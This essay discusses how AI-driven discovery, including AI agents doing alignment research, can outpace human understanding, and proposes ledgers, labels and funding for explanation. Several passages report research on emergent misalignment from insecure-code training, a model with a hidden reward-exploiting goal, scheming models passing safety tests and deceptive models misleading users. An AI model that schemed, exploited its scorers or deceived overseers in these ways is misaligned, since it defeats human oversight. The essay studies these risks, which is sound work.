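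People need a set of questions with answers they trust to measure how many errors two models share. They can then choose models that fail on different cases. The physics-based program DOCK3.7 is a useful check on AlphaFold 3 because it makes different errors, even though it is less accurate at placing molecules. But the overlap measured on old questions may not hold for new ones, just as a model's perfect record may not.

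Checking predictions against later experiments can catch errors that every model shares, because the answers don't come from a model. CASP does this well, since its organizers choose the proteins and score everyone's predictions. But in ordinary research, people choose which predictions to follow up. Chemists have made only a tiny share of the crystals that GNoME predicted to be stable, and they probably started with those that looked easiest to make. If so, their results would make the rest of the list look better than it is.

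The measurement also has to be independent of the prediction. Structural biologists now often use an AlphaFold model as a starting point for interpreting their own data, which saves a lot of work but could carry AlphaFold's errors into their results. In one protein, AlphaFold gave confidence scores above 90 out of 100 to two amino acids whose side chains it had pointed the wrong way. People who knew how to read a map of the protein's electrons could see the mistakes by comparing the model with the map.

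AlphaFold's success could make such people harder to find. Structural biologists have heard of grant and paper reviewers who think AlphaFold has made experiments redundant. The evidence for this is only anecdotal, but if funders came to agree with them, laboratories would measure fewer new proteins. AlphaFold's record would still look excellent, but there would be fewer new measurements to test it against.

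## What does this mean for overseeing AI that does AI research?

Biologists can accept any number of AlphaFold predictions without changing the proteins, which they can still measure in a laboratory. But in AI research, an unexplained result can be a training method or a safety test, so adopting it changes either the next system a laboratory has to check or how the laboratory checks it.

AI researchers used methods they couldn't explain long before AI systems helped find them. In 2020 Noam Shazeer of Google tried small changes to the layers of a language model and found that several improved its scores. Shazeer offered no reason and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Many leading language models have since used one of those changes. Batch normalization, a 2015 technique that speeds up training, was introduced with the explanation that it stops the inputs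 to each layer from shifting around. In 2018 researchers at MIT put the shifting back, and the networks trained about as well as before.

Neither case did much obvious harm. Both methods affected how well networks learn, which is easy to measure. It is much harder to measure whether a method has changed what a model will do in situations nobody has tested.

### How the loop works

If AI systems do more of the research, the process could go like this:

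1. An AI system finds a training method, and the laboratory adopts it because scores rise.
2. The laboratory trains its next model with that method. Nobody knows why the method works, so people are worse at predicting what else it has changed.
3. The laboratory tests the new model, partly with tests that AI systems wrote and graded.
4. The model passes, so the laboratory judges it safe and puts it to work on research.
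5. The new model finds the next training method and writes the next tests.

Something like step 2 has already happened in research done by people. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. On some questions about unrelated subjects, the model then gave disturbing answers about a fifth of the time, such as that AI should enslave people. Training on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a class didn't have this effect. Someone who had read all 6,000 examples would probably have expected the model to write bad code, but not to give answers like these.

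If the tests in step 3 are good enough, they will catch such surprises, and it may not matter that nobody predicted them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why the tests might not be good enough. They examine a plan for automating alignment research in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate whether the next one is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is reassuring, people deploy the next generation, which then helps assess the one after it.

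At first, people set the targets and judge what the evidence shows. Later, the agents also invent their own measures of alignment and assemble the safety assessment, perhaps using concepts that people don't share. People are then in the position of a funding body reading its grantees' reports. If an agent's measure has an unnoticed flaw, all later research aimed at scoring well on it inherits that flaw. Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work.

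Researchers usually find their mistakes eventually because later experiments go wrong. Physicists gave up the aether, the supposed medium for light waves, after experiments failed to detect it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a laboratory can't safely rely on this with a powerful AI system, because it may discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

### How far has this gone?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company where people wrote code themselves until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and now have agents that can write entire files. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about where this leads. Some took the possibility of a dramatic acceleration seriously, while others saw AI as a mundane extension of existing research software.

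METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. By that estimate, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

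The estimate is rough. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and deciding whether a model is safe is not one of them. Research on making models more capable could therefore speed up more than research on checking them.

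METR measured pace. A laboratory could double its pace and still know why its methods work, but people would have half as long to find out why they work before the next model arrived.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, although one of METR's most important findings is that there is no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. This is ordinary secrecy, which Anthropic could end by publishing the evidence. Publishing wouldn't settle everything, though, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

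METR caught a weak argument when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was low, partly on the basis of a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) replied in May that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and METR knew from its own research how badly people judge such things. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's August report. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviewers could see the weakness in the February argument because they understood what a survey can and can't show. That would have been harder if the argument had rested on a test that nobody could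 explain.

### Alignment research by AI agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do alignment research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with the user instead of telling the truth). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their results.

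The agents had three to five benchmarks to improve for each problem. For each one, the team calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (*score* − *baseline*) / (1 − *baseline*)

It then took the geometric mean, which is low if a method does badly on any one benchmark. If a method closes 90, 90 and 1 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 60 percent but the geometric mean is 20 percent. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

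The team checked whether the improvements were real by using a benchmark that the agents never saw. The leading method beat the untrained model on it for all ten problems. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly reduced the bad behavior in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI system tests another in risky scenarios. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over.

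Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The team acknowledges that the comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Most of these methods weren't very mysterious. For sycophancy, 98 percent of them trained the model on its own better answers, an idea already in the literature. Before each attempt, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, the data and the reasons for trying it, and a separate AI monitor rejected the method if the paper didn't match the code. The papers are a sensible precaution, but they record only why the agent expected the method to work, which may not be why it did.

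The agents' later methods were more complicated and scored higher. But among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and high scores was weaker or reversed, so a laboratory might be able to require simpler methods without lowering scores much. Unfamiliar ideas are harder to exclude. When the team made agents propose more novel methods, the result was much better at reducing power-seeking in the Petri audits but worse at reducing sycophancy. If novelty sometimes improves results, laboratories will have a reason to use methods that people know less about.

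In the experiment closest to the loop, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Over about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the model to 65 percent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That set contained only about 2,400 examples, which a person could read in a 40-hour week at a minute each.

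That is an impressive result, but the check was weaker than in the main experiments because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score. In the main experiments, Petri was a separate test that nobody had used to choose a method. The team points out that the result covers only the ten problems it measured. It also didn't test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. As the insecure code experiment showed, people can read every training example and still not foresee what the model will learn from them.

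### Ten papers with one assumption

People can draw too strong a conclusion from a set of studies even if each one is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each find evidence against scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose people initially think a new model has a 20 percent chance of scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming model would pass every test. The chance of scheming after ten passes is then about 2.5 percent, a hundred times higher. Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

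To avoid this mistake, someone has to know what each paper assumes. Human researchers have the same problem, but agents with the same training data and weights are likely to share more assumptions, and they can produce far more papers than anyone can compare.

### Losing track without a takeover

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warn more broadly that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and that the technology is advancing faster than people's understanding of how it works, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. Meanwhile, AI systems are getting better at modeling people, including their fears and their need to belong. Horvitz and West think time to understand these systems is running short.

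When people reward AI-written research that looks right to them, training tends to remove the mistakes they notice and leave the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen even if no system intends to mislead anyone. A system that is good at predicting what reviewers will notice would presumably make the problem worse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, even without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. Those institutions serve people partly because they need people to run them, and that need shrinks as AI takes over the work. Similarly, an AI laboratory that needs researchers to run its experiments ends up with people who understand why its methods work, because they learn this on the job. If agents run the experiments, somebody has to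 fund the work of understanding those methods separately, and that work won't raise the next score.

This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has yet measured such a loss in a laboratory. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of this kind assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. In a laboratory, progress might stall when a method fails and nobody can fix it. That would give the laboratory a strong reason to put effort into understanding its methods, unless the agents could fix the method themselves.

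### What would people still have to understand?

AI can help people understand the methods it discovers. People need to read only about the winning methods, not all 1,601 that Chen and colleagues produced, which would take one person 40 working weeks at an hour per paper. Agents can then run experiments to show which part of a method matters. The team ran one such experiment, which suggested that the training objective mattered more than the data. People would still have to know enough to say what result would disprove an explanation, and an explanation is worth less if the model giving it might be deceptive.

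A laboratory can also test how a model behaves without knowing why it behaves that way, but it then has to understand the test. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Anyone who knows why the test works would see the problem. Testing is also getting harder. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when agents work for days at a time, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities models use in AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

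Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can reveal things that talking to the model doesn't. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal: to get high scores from the programs that rate models during training, even by exploiting those programs' known quirks. They then asked four teams to find the goal. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded within three days. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The successful teams needed to know what the scoring programs were to recognize the goal.

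Researchers at OpenAI used similar tools in 2025 to work out why training on insecure code had strange effects. They traced much of the problem to a signal inside the model that also responds to morally dubious characters in ordinary text. A few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to undo the damage. The explanation was quick and useful, but the researchers knew which behavior they were trying to explain, and Marks's teams knew there was a goal to find. A laboratory that has trained a new model with an unfamiliar method doesn't know whether there is anything to look for.

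## What could keep human understanding up to date?

A laboratory can keep a record of which of its methods nobody can explain, even if it doesn't know what to look for inside a new model. Some proposals start with such records. Others would change what universities and funders reward, or have AI systems teach their discoveries to people. Hardly anyone has tested these ideas, so most of the evidence for them is indirect.

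### Keeping track of what nobody can explain

Zittrain wants society to keep a balance sheet of its intellectual debt, so that researchers can see which debts have become risky and work on those first. They can leave a good pizza recipe invented by machine learning unexplained, even if it pairs peanut butter with banana, but unexplained health predictions are riskier.

Companies keep many of the relevant data sets and algorithms secret. Zittrain suggests that once a system reaches a certain level of public use, its owner might have to give academics a copy or place one in escrow with a third party. He compares this to patents, which inventors get only if they publish how their inventions work.

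Researchers with a copy of a system could test it on cases its owner never tried, much as the Basel team did when it altered the proteins it gave to binding models. They still wouldn't know why the system works, and someone would have to keep the copy current. A company's own record of what it can't explain would also miss gaps in understanding that arise when its systems interact with those of other companies. Two Amazon sellers' pricing rules together drove a book's price past a million dollars, though neither seller had an unexplained rule to record.

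Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for scientific results:

1. Authors who report an AI-found result state whether any person can explain why it holds.
2. Authors whose argument relies on a result that nobody understands say so.
3. Funders pay for the work of explaining verified findings, and universities give credit for it.
4. This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect which goals people pursue.

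The first two rules have something like a track record. Cephalon states on modafinil's label that the mechanism is unknown, which takes almost no effort but hasn't produced an explanation. Complexity theorists stated the exponential time hypothesis in every theorem that assumed it, so when the hypothesis fell, they could quickly list the results that had lost their support.

A label about understanding is also easier to enforce than a rule about AI use, because anyone can ask researchers to explain a result, but nobody can see whether they consulted a chatbot in private. However, neither "yes" nor "no" would fit a half-explained drug such as modafinil well. If journals treated unexplained results as second-rate, authors would have a reason to exaggerate what they understood. Readers would also stop noticing the label if most papers ended up with the same one.

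Celik and Al-Hashimi want a much more detailed record. A research team would draw a map connecting its questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes, with circles for items that came from people and squares for items that came from AI. Arrows would show, for example, which source supports a claim and which assumption it rests on. If a test failed, the team could follow the arrows to everything that needed rechecking. The team could also spot a ring of claims that support only each other.

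The map includes decision gates, such as the point where a team turns a result into a published claim. The team can't pass a gate until someone has checked what the next step depends on, or a named person has accepted the risk. At each gate, a researcher follows five steps with the initials PAUSE: pin down the claim, ask and challenge, uncover assumptions and alternatives, scrutinize the evidence, and exercise judgment. The researcher then accepts, revises, rejects or defers the claim.

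In Celik and Al-Hashimi's worked example, an AI system proposes a robot controller that follows a path more accurately in simulation. Before treating the controller as ready for use, the team notices that nobody has compared the simulated sensor noise with that of real sensors. Nobody tuned the old controller as carefully as the new one either, so better tuning may explain part of the improvement. The team checks the noise, schedules hardware tests and puts off deciding whether to use the controller.

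The example is invented, and nobody has yet tested the method on real teams. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to think before accepting it. They propose a trial with planted errors to compare PAUSE with ordinary AI use, a generic checklist and a delay of the same length. The delay is a good control because people might catch more errors simply by stopping for a while.

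AI agents could draw much of the map, but people would have to check it, which takes time. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that a polished diagram can make a weak argument look strong and that a recorded check may have been superficial. The map also shows only whether someone has checked a claim, not whether anyone can explain why it is true, so a team could pass every gate with a program full of results nobody can explain. Adding Heidari and Mohseni's label to each claim would be an easy fix.

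### Which result should people explain first?

Suppose a research agency keeps a list of four results that nobody fully understands. For each one, it scores the severity of failure from 1 to 5 and counts the dependants, meaning the other findings, products or models that rely on the result. It adds one to that count to include the result itself, then multiplies the total by the severity score. The last two columns add a rough chance that the result fails. All the numbers are made up.

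| Result | Cost of failure | Dependants | Score | Chance of failure | Score × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2 | 500 | 1,002 | 0.001% | 0.01 |
| AI-found training method for new AI models | 5 | 20 | 105 | 10% | 10.5 |
| Modafinil | 4 | 10 | 44 | 2% | 0.9 |
| ART, the enzyme system with no known job | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |

If the agency considered only cost and dependants, it would explain the Riemann proof first, by a wide margin. But several proof checkers have accepted that proof, so the agency has almost no reason to expect it to fail. If it did, mathematicians would mostly have to put "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" back into their theorems. When the agency also considers the chance of failure, the proof drops from first to last and the training method moves to the top.

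Heidari and Mohseni's priority rule includes how bad a failure would be and the number of dependants, but not how likely the failure is. A funder who followed it literally could spend a lot of money on results that are already very safe.

Mathematicians have a different reason to study the Riemann proof, which the ledger doesn't count. The proof may contain ideas they can use elsewhere. Studying it may also take less work than it first seemed. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge has since called his figure of 250,000 pages a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages, and he suspects that most of it is unnecessary.

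The least reliable column is the chance of failure, because people who can't explain a result have trouble estimating how likely it is to fail. If the training method's true chance of failure were below about 0.8 percent, modafinil would rank first. The agency should also consider how hard each explanation is to find. A laboratory might learn in a few days which part of a training method matters, whereas pharmacologists have studied modafinil for decades. The agency would have to update the ledger regularly, because ART would move up as soon as companies began planning gene editors around it.

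### Could AI systems teach people what they know?

A ledger shows where experts should spend their time, but they still have to explain the results. AI might help them do that faster. The grandmasters had only AlphaZero's examples to learn from, but experts can also ask a language model questions.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using that ability. In agentic interpretability, a model converses with a user, works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and teaches accordingly. The model takes the initiative, for example by clarifying something the user hasn't asked about. The user gets better at predicting what the model will do.

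They give a hypothetical example of a language model that plays chess like AlphaZero. The model finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It introduces a concept that no human has named, "super_chess_37", and sets puzzles slightly harder than the player could solve alone. The player can ask it questions. This method follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn most from tasks they can manage only with guidance. The "Teacher AI" that Krenn and Champion want for physics is much the same idea.

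An invented name is useful because a machine's concept may not match any existing word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way of making new words for a small language model called Gemma. They added one invented word to its vocabulary and left the rest of the model unchanged. They then adjusted the numbers that represent the word until requests using it produced the kind of answer they wanted, such as a short or flattering one.

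Across seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. The researchers could then ask Gemma what a word meant, although nobody had given it a definition. To test a definition, they substituted it for the word in the request and checked whether Gemma behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

Gemma's longer definitions closed 83 percent of the gap on average, but some were poor. In one case, Gemma could use a concept that it couldn't describe well. The new word made Gemma use "like" about as often as the training examples did, but Gemma's definition of the word closed only 32 percent of the gap.

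In a stranger case, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the word for one-sentence answers, which made no sense to the researchers. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. An explanation can evidently work between two AI systems while a person learns nothing from it.

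Studies with people are slow and expensive, and every learner starts with different knowledge, so Kim and colleagues suggest testing AI teachers on language models as stand-in students during development. However, a stand-in might learn very well from an explanation like "lack" that may not help a person. Stand-ins could help developers discard bad teaching methods, but only studies with people can show that a method helps people learn.

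Kim and colleagues also warn that agentic interpretability relies on a cooperative model. A conversation may not reveal everything important about a model, especially one that is trying to deceive the user. They think examining the model's internals directly may be better for high-stakes safety work. The risk seems built into the method, because a model can use an accurate picture of what the user knows to predict what the user won't notice.

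As a partial remedy for deception, Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers alter a model's internals while it explains itself, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with evidence it doesn't control. This is only a suggestion so far. Kim and colleagues also note that models often don't know why they behave as they do, so even an honest model may give wrong explanations.

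### How can people tell a real explanation from a persuasive one?

A real explanation should help people make better predictions, not just make them more confident, as any persuasive explanation does. Kim and colleagues therefore propose testing learners on new examples. Someone who has studied the chess concept super_chess_37 would judge whether it applies to unfamiliar positions, and researchers would compare the answers with the model's.

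The examples don't have to be numerous. On 20 yes-or-no questions, someone who is guessing will get at least 15 right only about 2 percent of the time, while someone who is right 80 percent of the time will reach 15 in about four attempts out of five.

For unexplained results, though, people shouldn't be judged on how well they agree with the model, because someone who had absorbed its mistakes would score well. The grandmaster study had the same weakness. The correct answers should come from another source, such as a laboratory, and some questions should cover cases where the model is wrong.

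A rival explanation would also help. Suppose an AI system says that a drug works by blocking a certain protein. Researchers could ask a second system for the most convincing alternative it can find, then look for an experiment in which the two explanations predict different results. The polymyxin B experiment in the research on the antibiotic NG1 was similar. If nobody can think of an experiment that would count against an explanation, its persuasiveness is little reason to believe it.

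A false explanation may still pass this kind of testing if it predicts correctly in every case people try. The theory that acids cure scurvy would have passed any test that compared lemons only with water. The useful case in Lind's trial was the sailors given vinegar, which is acidic but did not cure them.

### Examinations, credit and funding

Universities could apply a similar test to researchers. Heidari and Mohseni think doctoral programs should stop policing AI use and instead test what students can do without it. Students would defend their methods aloud, carry out analyses live and critique work they hadn't seen. Celik and Al-Hashimi would add the map of claims, so that an examiner could pick one claim and ask how the conclusion would change if that claim were wrong. A student who had memorized an AI system's explanation would probably struggle to answer.

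The case for these examinations rests on studies such as Shen and Tamkin's, in which programmers who used AI finished their tasks but did worse on a quiz they took without it. No one has shown that the examinations preserve a field's skills. Examining 50 candidates a year would also take a department 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, if three examiners each spent four hours on every candidate. For a result that no one can explain, the examiners wouldn't know what a good answer sounds like, but they could at least find out whether the student knows where the explanation is missing.

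Researchers also need a reason to write explanations. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) recalls putting what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of his final invited conference talk. He had already left academia and hoped a younger mathematician would write it up, but he later realized that by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up." This is one person's experience, but AI companies that announce hundreds of theorems at once could have the same effect on a much larger scale.

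Heidari and Mohseni would give more credit for review articles, textbooks and teaching. They would have universities judge researchers on a few works of the researchers' own choosing, and judge mentors by what their former students go on to do rather than by how many papers they wrote together. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, goes further and would redefine a mathematician as someone who works on human understanding of mathematics, and give credit accordingly. This kind of work would be harder for universities to measure than papers, because former students' careers take years to develop and AI can now write a passable textbook as well as a passable paper.

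One large reward already depends on understanding. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann hypothesis "the most classical and compelling" of its prize problems. But the institute won't pay the $1 million for Alpöge's proof until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). This gives Alpöge a good reason to help people understand the proof, but other mathematicians may do most of that work, and they have less to gain unless the institute shares the money with them.

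Funders have started to pay for explanation directly. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in the effort, which will pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research.

If all $15 million went to the 719 manuscripts then left in OpenAI's collection, each would get about $21,000, enough to pay someone who costs $100,000 a year to employ for roughly two and a half months. That could be enough for many of the papers, but the $15 million includes resources as well as money, and the companies keep producing results. Two of the partners produced many of the results that these mathematicians will judge, so the mathematicians need to be free to publish unwelcome conclusions.

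*ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes an open website that mathematicians are also building, where they can examine, correct and eventually validate AI-generated proofs, and record who contributed what. The site will need people willing to spend time on other people's proofs, so it depends on the same changes in how credit is given.

### Could the money save more lives elsewhere?

The main objection to all of this is that explaining a result that already works takes time and money that could go toward finding a new cure. Heidari and Mohseni give four replies.

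They first point out that their rules don't stop doctors from using an unexplained treatment that has passed its trials. This answers the charge that patients would have to wait, but not the concern of a funder with a fixed budget, who has to take the money for explanations from something else.

They also argue that people who use results nobody understands lose some ability to anticipate and correct the consequences. This loss matters much more in some cases than in others. Suppose $10 million could either find a treatment that saves 200 lives or explain one that is already in use. If the existing treatment might have a hidden flaw that would kill 10,000 people, the explanation can be expected to save more lives only if it has more than a 2 percent chance of preventing those deaths. If the worst plausible flaw would kill 100, the explanation would save fewer lives than the new treatment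 even if it were certain to prevent those deaths.

For ordinary drugs, the chance may well be below 2 percent. Knowing how aspirin worked didn't lead anyone to expect its link to Reye's syndrome, which doctors found by studying patients. Funders who want to prevent hidden harms from such drugs would often do better to pay for more patient monitoring. But an explanation can lead to new treatments, so money spent on finding one sometimes contributes to discovery too.

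Their third reply is that, to survive, humanity needs people who can rebuild, revise or replace the systems it depends on. That is a strong reason to understand AI systems that run laboratories or power grids, but it hardly applies to a sleep drug.

Finally, they accept that speed sometimes matters more than understanding, even in how scientists do the research. They propose an urgent-need track for cases where handing the whole investigation to AI would save many lives, though people would still decide the goals. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and the people affected or their legitimate representatives would have to approve the decision democratically. The researchers would disclose the decision, and explaining the results would take priority afterward.

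In a fast-moving epidemic, a democratic decision would probably come too late unless a legislature had agreed on the rules in advance. Every funder might also consider its own disease exceptional. Still, people will make such decisions anyway, and a formal track would at least record what they postponed.

Heidari and Mohseni concede that, despite these replies, money spent on explanations isn't available for new discoveries. They think understanding is worth paying for partly for its own sake and partly because people can't govern a world they don't understand. Someone who values only saving lives could accept most of their labeling rules, which are cheap, and still reject much of the spending on explanations.

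### Is some loss of understanding the price of discovery?

Carter thinks people who want real breakthroughs from AI may have to accept that some results will be hard to understand. Major advances such as quantum mechanics changed the concepts scientists used, and scientists took a generation to adjust. AI systems could make such changes in months. Carter also cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that AI programs built around human knowledge have repeatedly lost to programs that rely on more computing power. If the same is true of science, requiring AI to work with human concepts would hold it back.

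Some things may be impossible to explain. Zittrain discusses the philosopher David Weinberger's suggestion that some natural relationships can be predicted with enough computing power but are too complicated for any simple theory. If so, money spent looking for a theory would be wasted, and nobody would know when to stop looking.

Carter thinks scientists should build new places to store and question AI findings, along with AI systems that specialize in explaining them, as a "translation layer" between human and machine science. Carter doesn't want to slow discovery down. András Juhász of Oxford takes a similar position on mathematics in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but he doesn't want to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

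This is a reasonable compromise, but Carter underestimates the risk that people will deploy discoveries they can't interpret. People often do, as with lithium and modafinil, yet he worries that such discoveries will sit unused, since "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed." A translation layer would itself be an AI system whose explanations might be persuasive but wrong, so people would have to test them against new experiments, like any other explanations.

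How much discovery people must give up for understanding is partly an empirical question, and the answer will differ between fields. Krenn's program Theseus produces readable designs, apparently without giving up much, but his team's design for detecting gravitational waves from neutron stars lost half its sensitivity when they simplified it. Astronomers could build the more sensitive version and learn from the simpler one, but they would first need to check that both work for the same reason.
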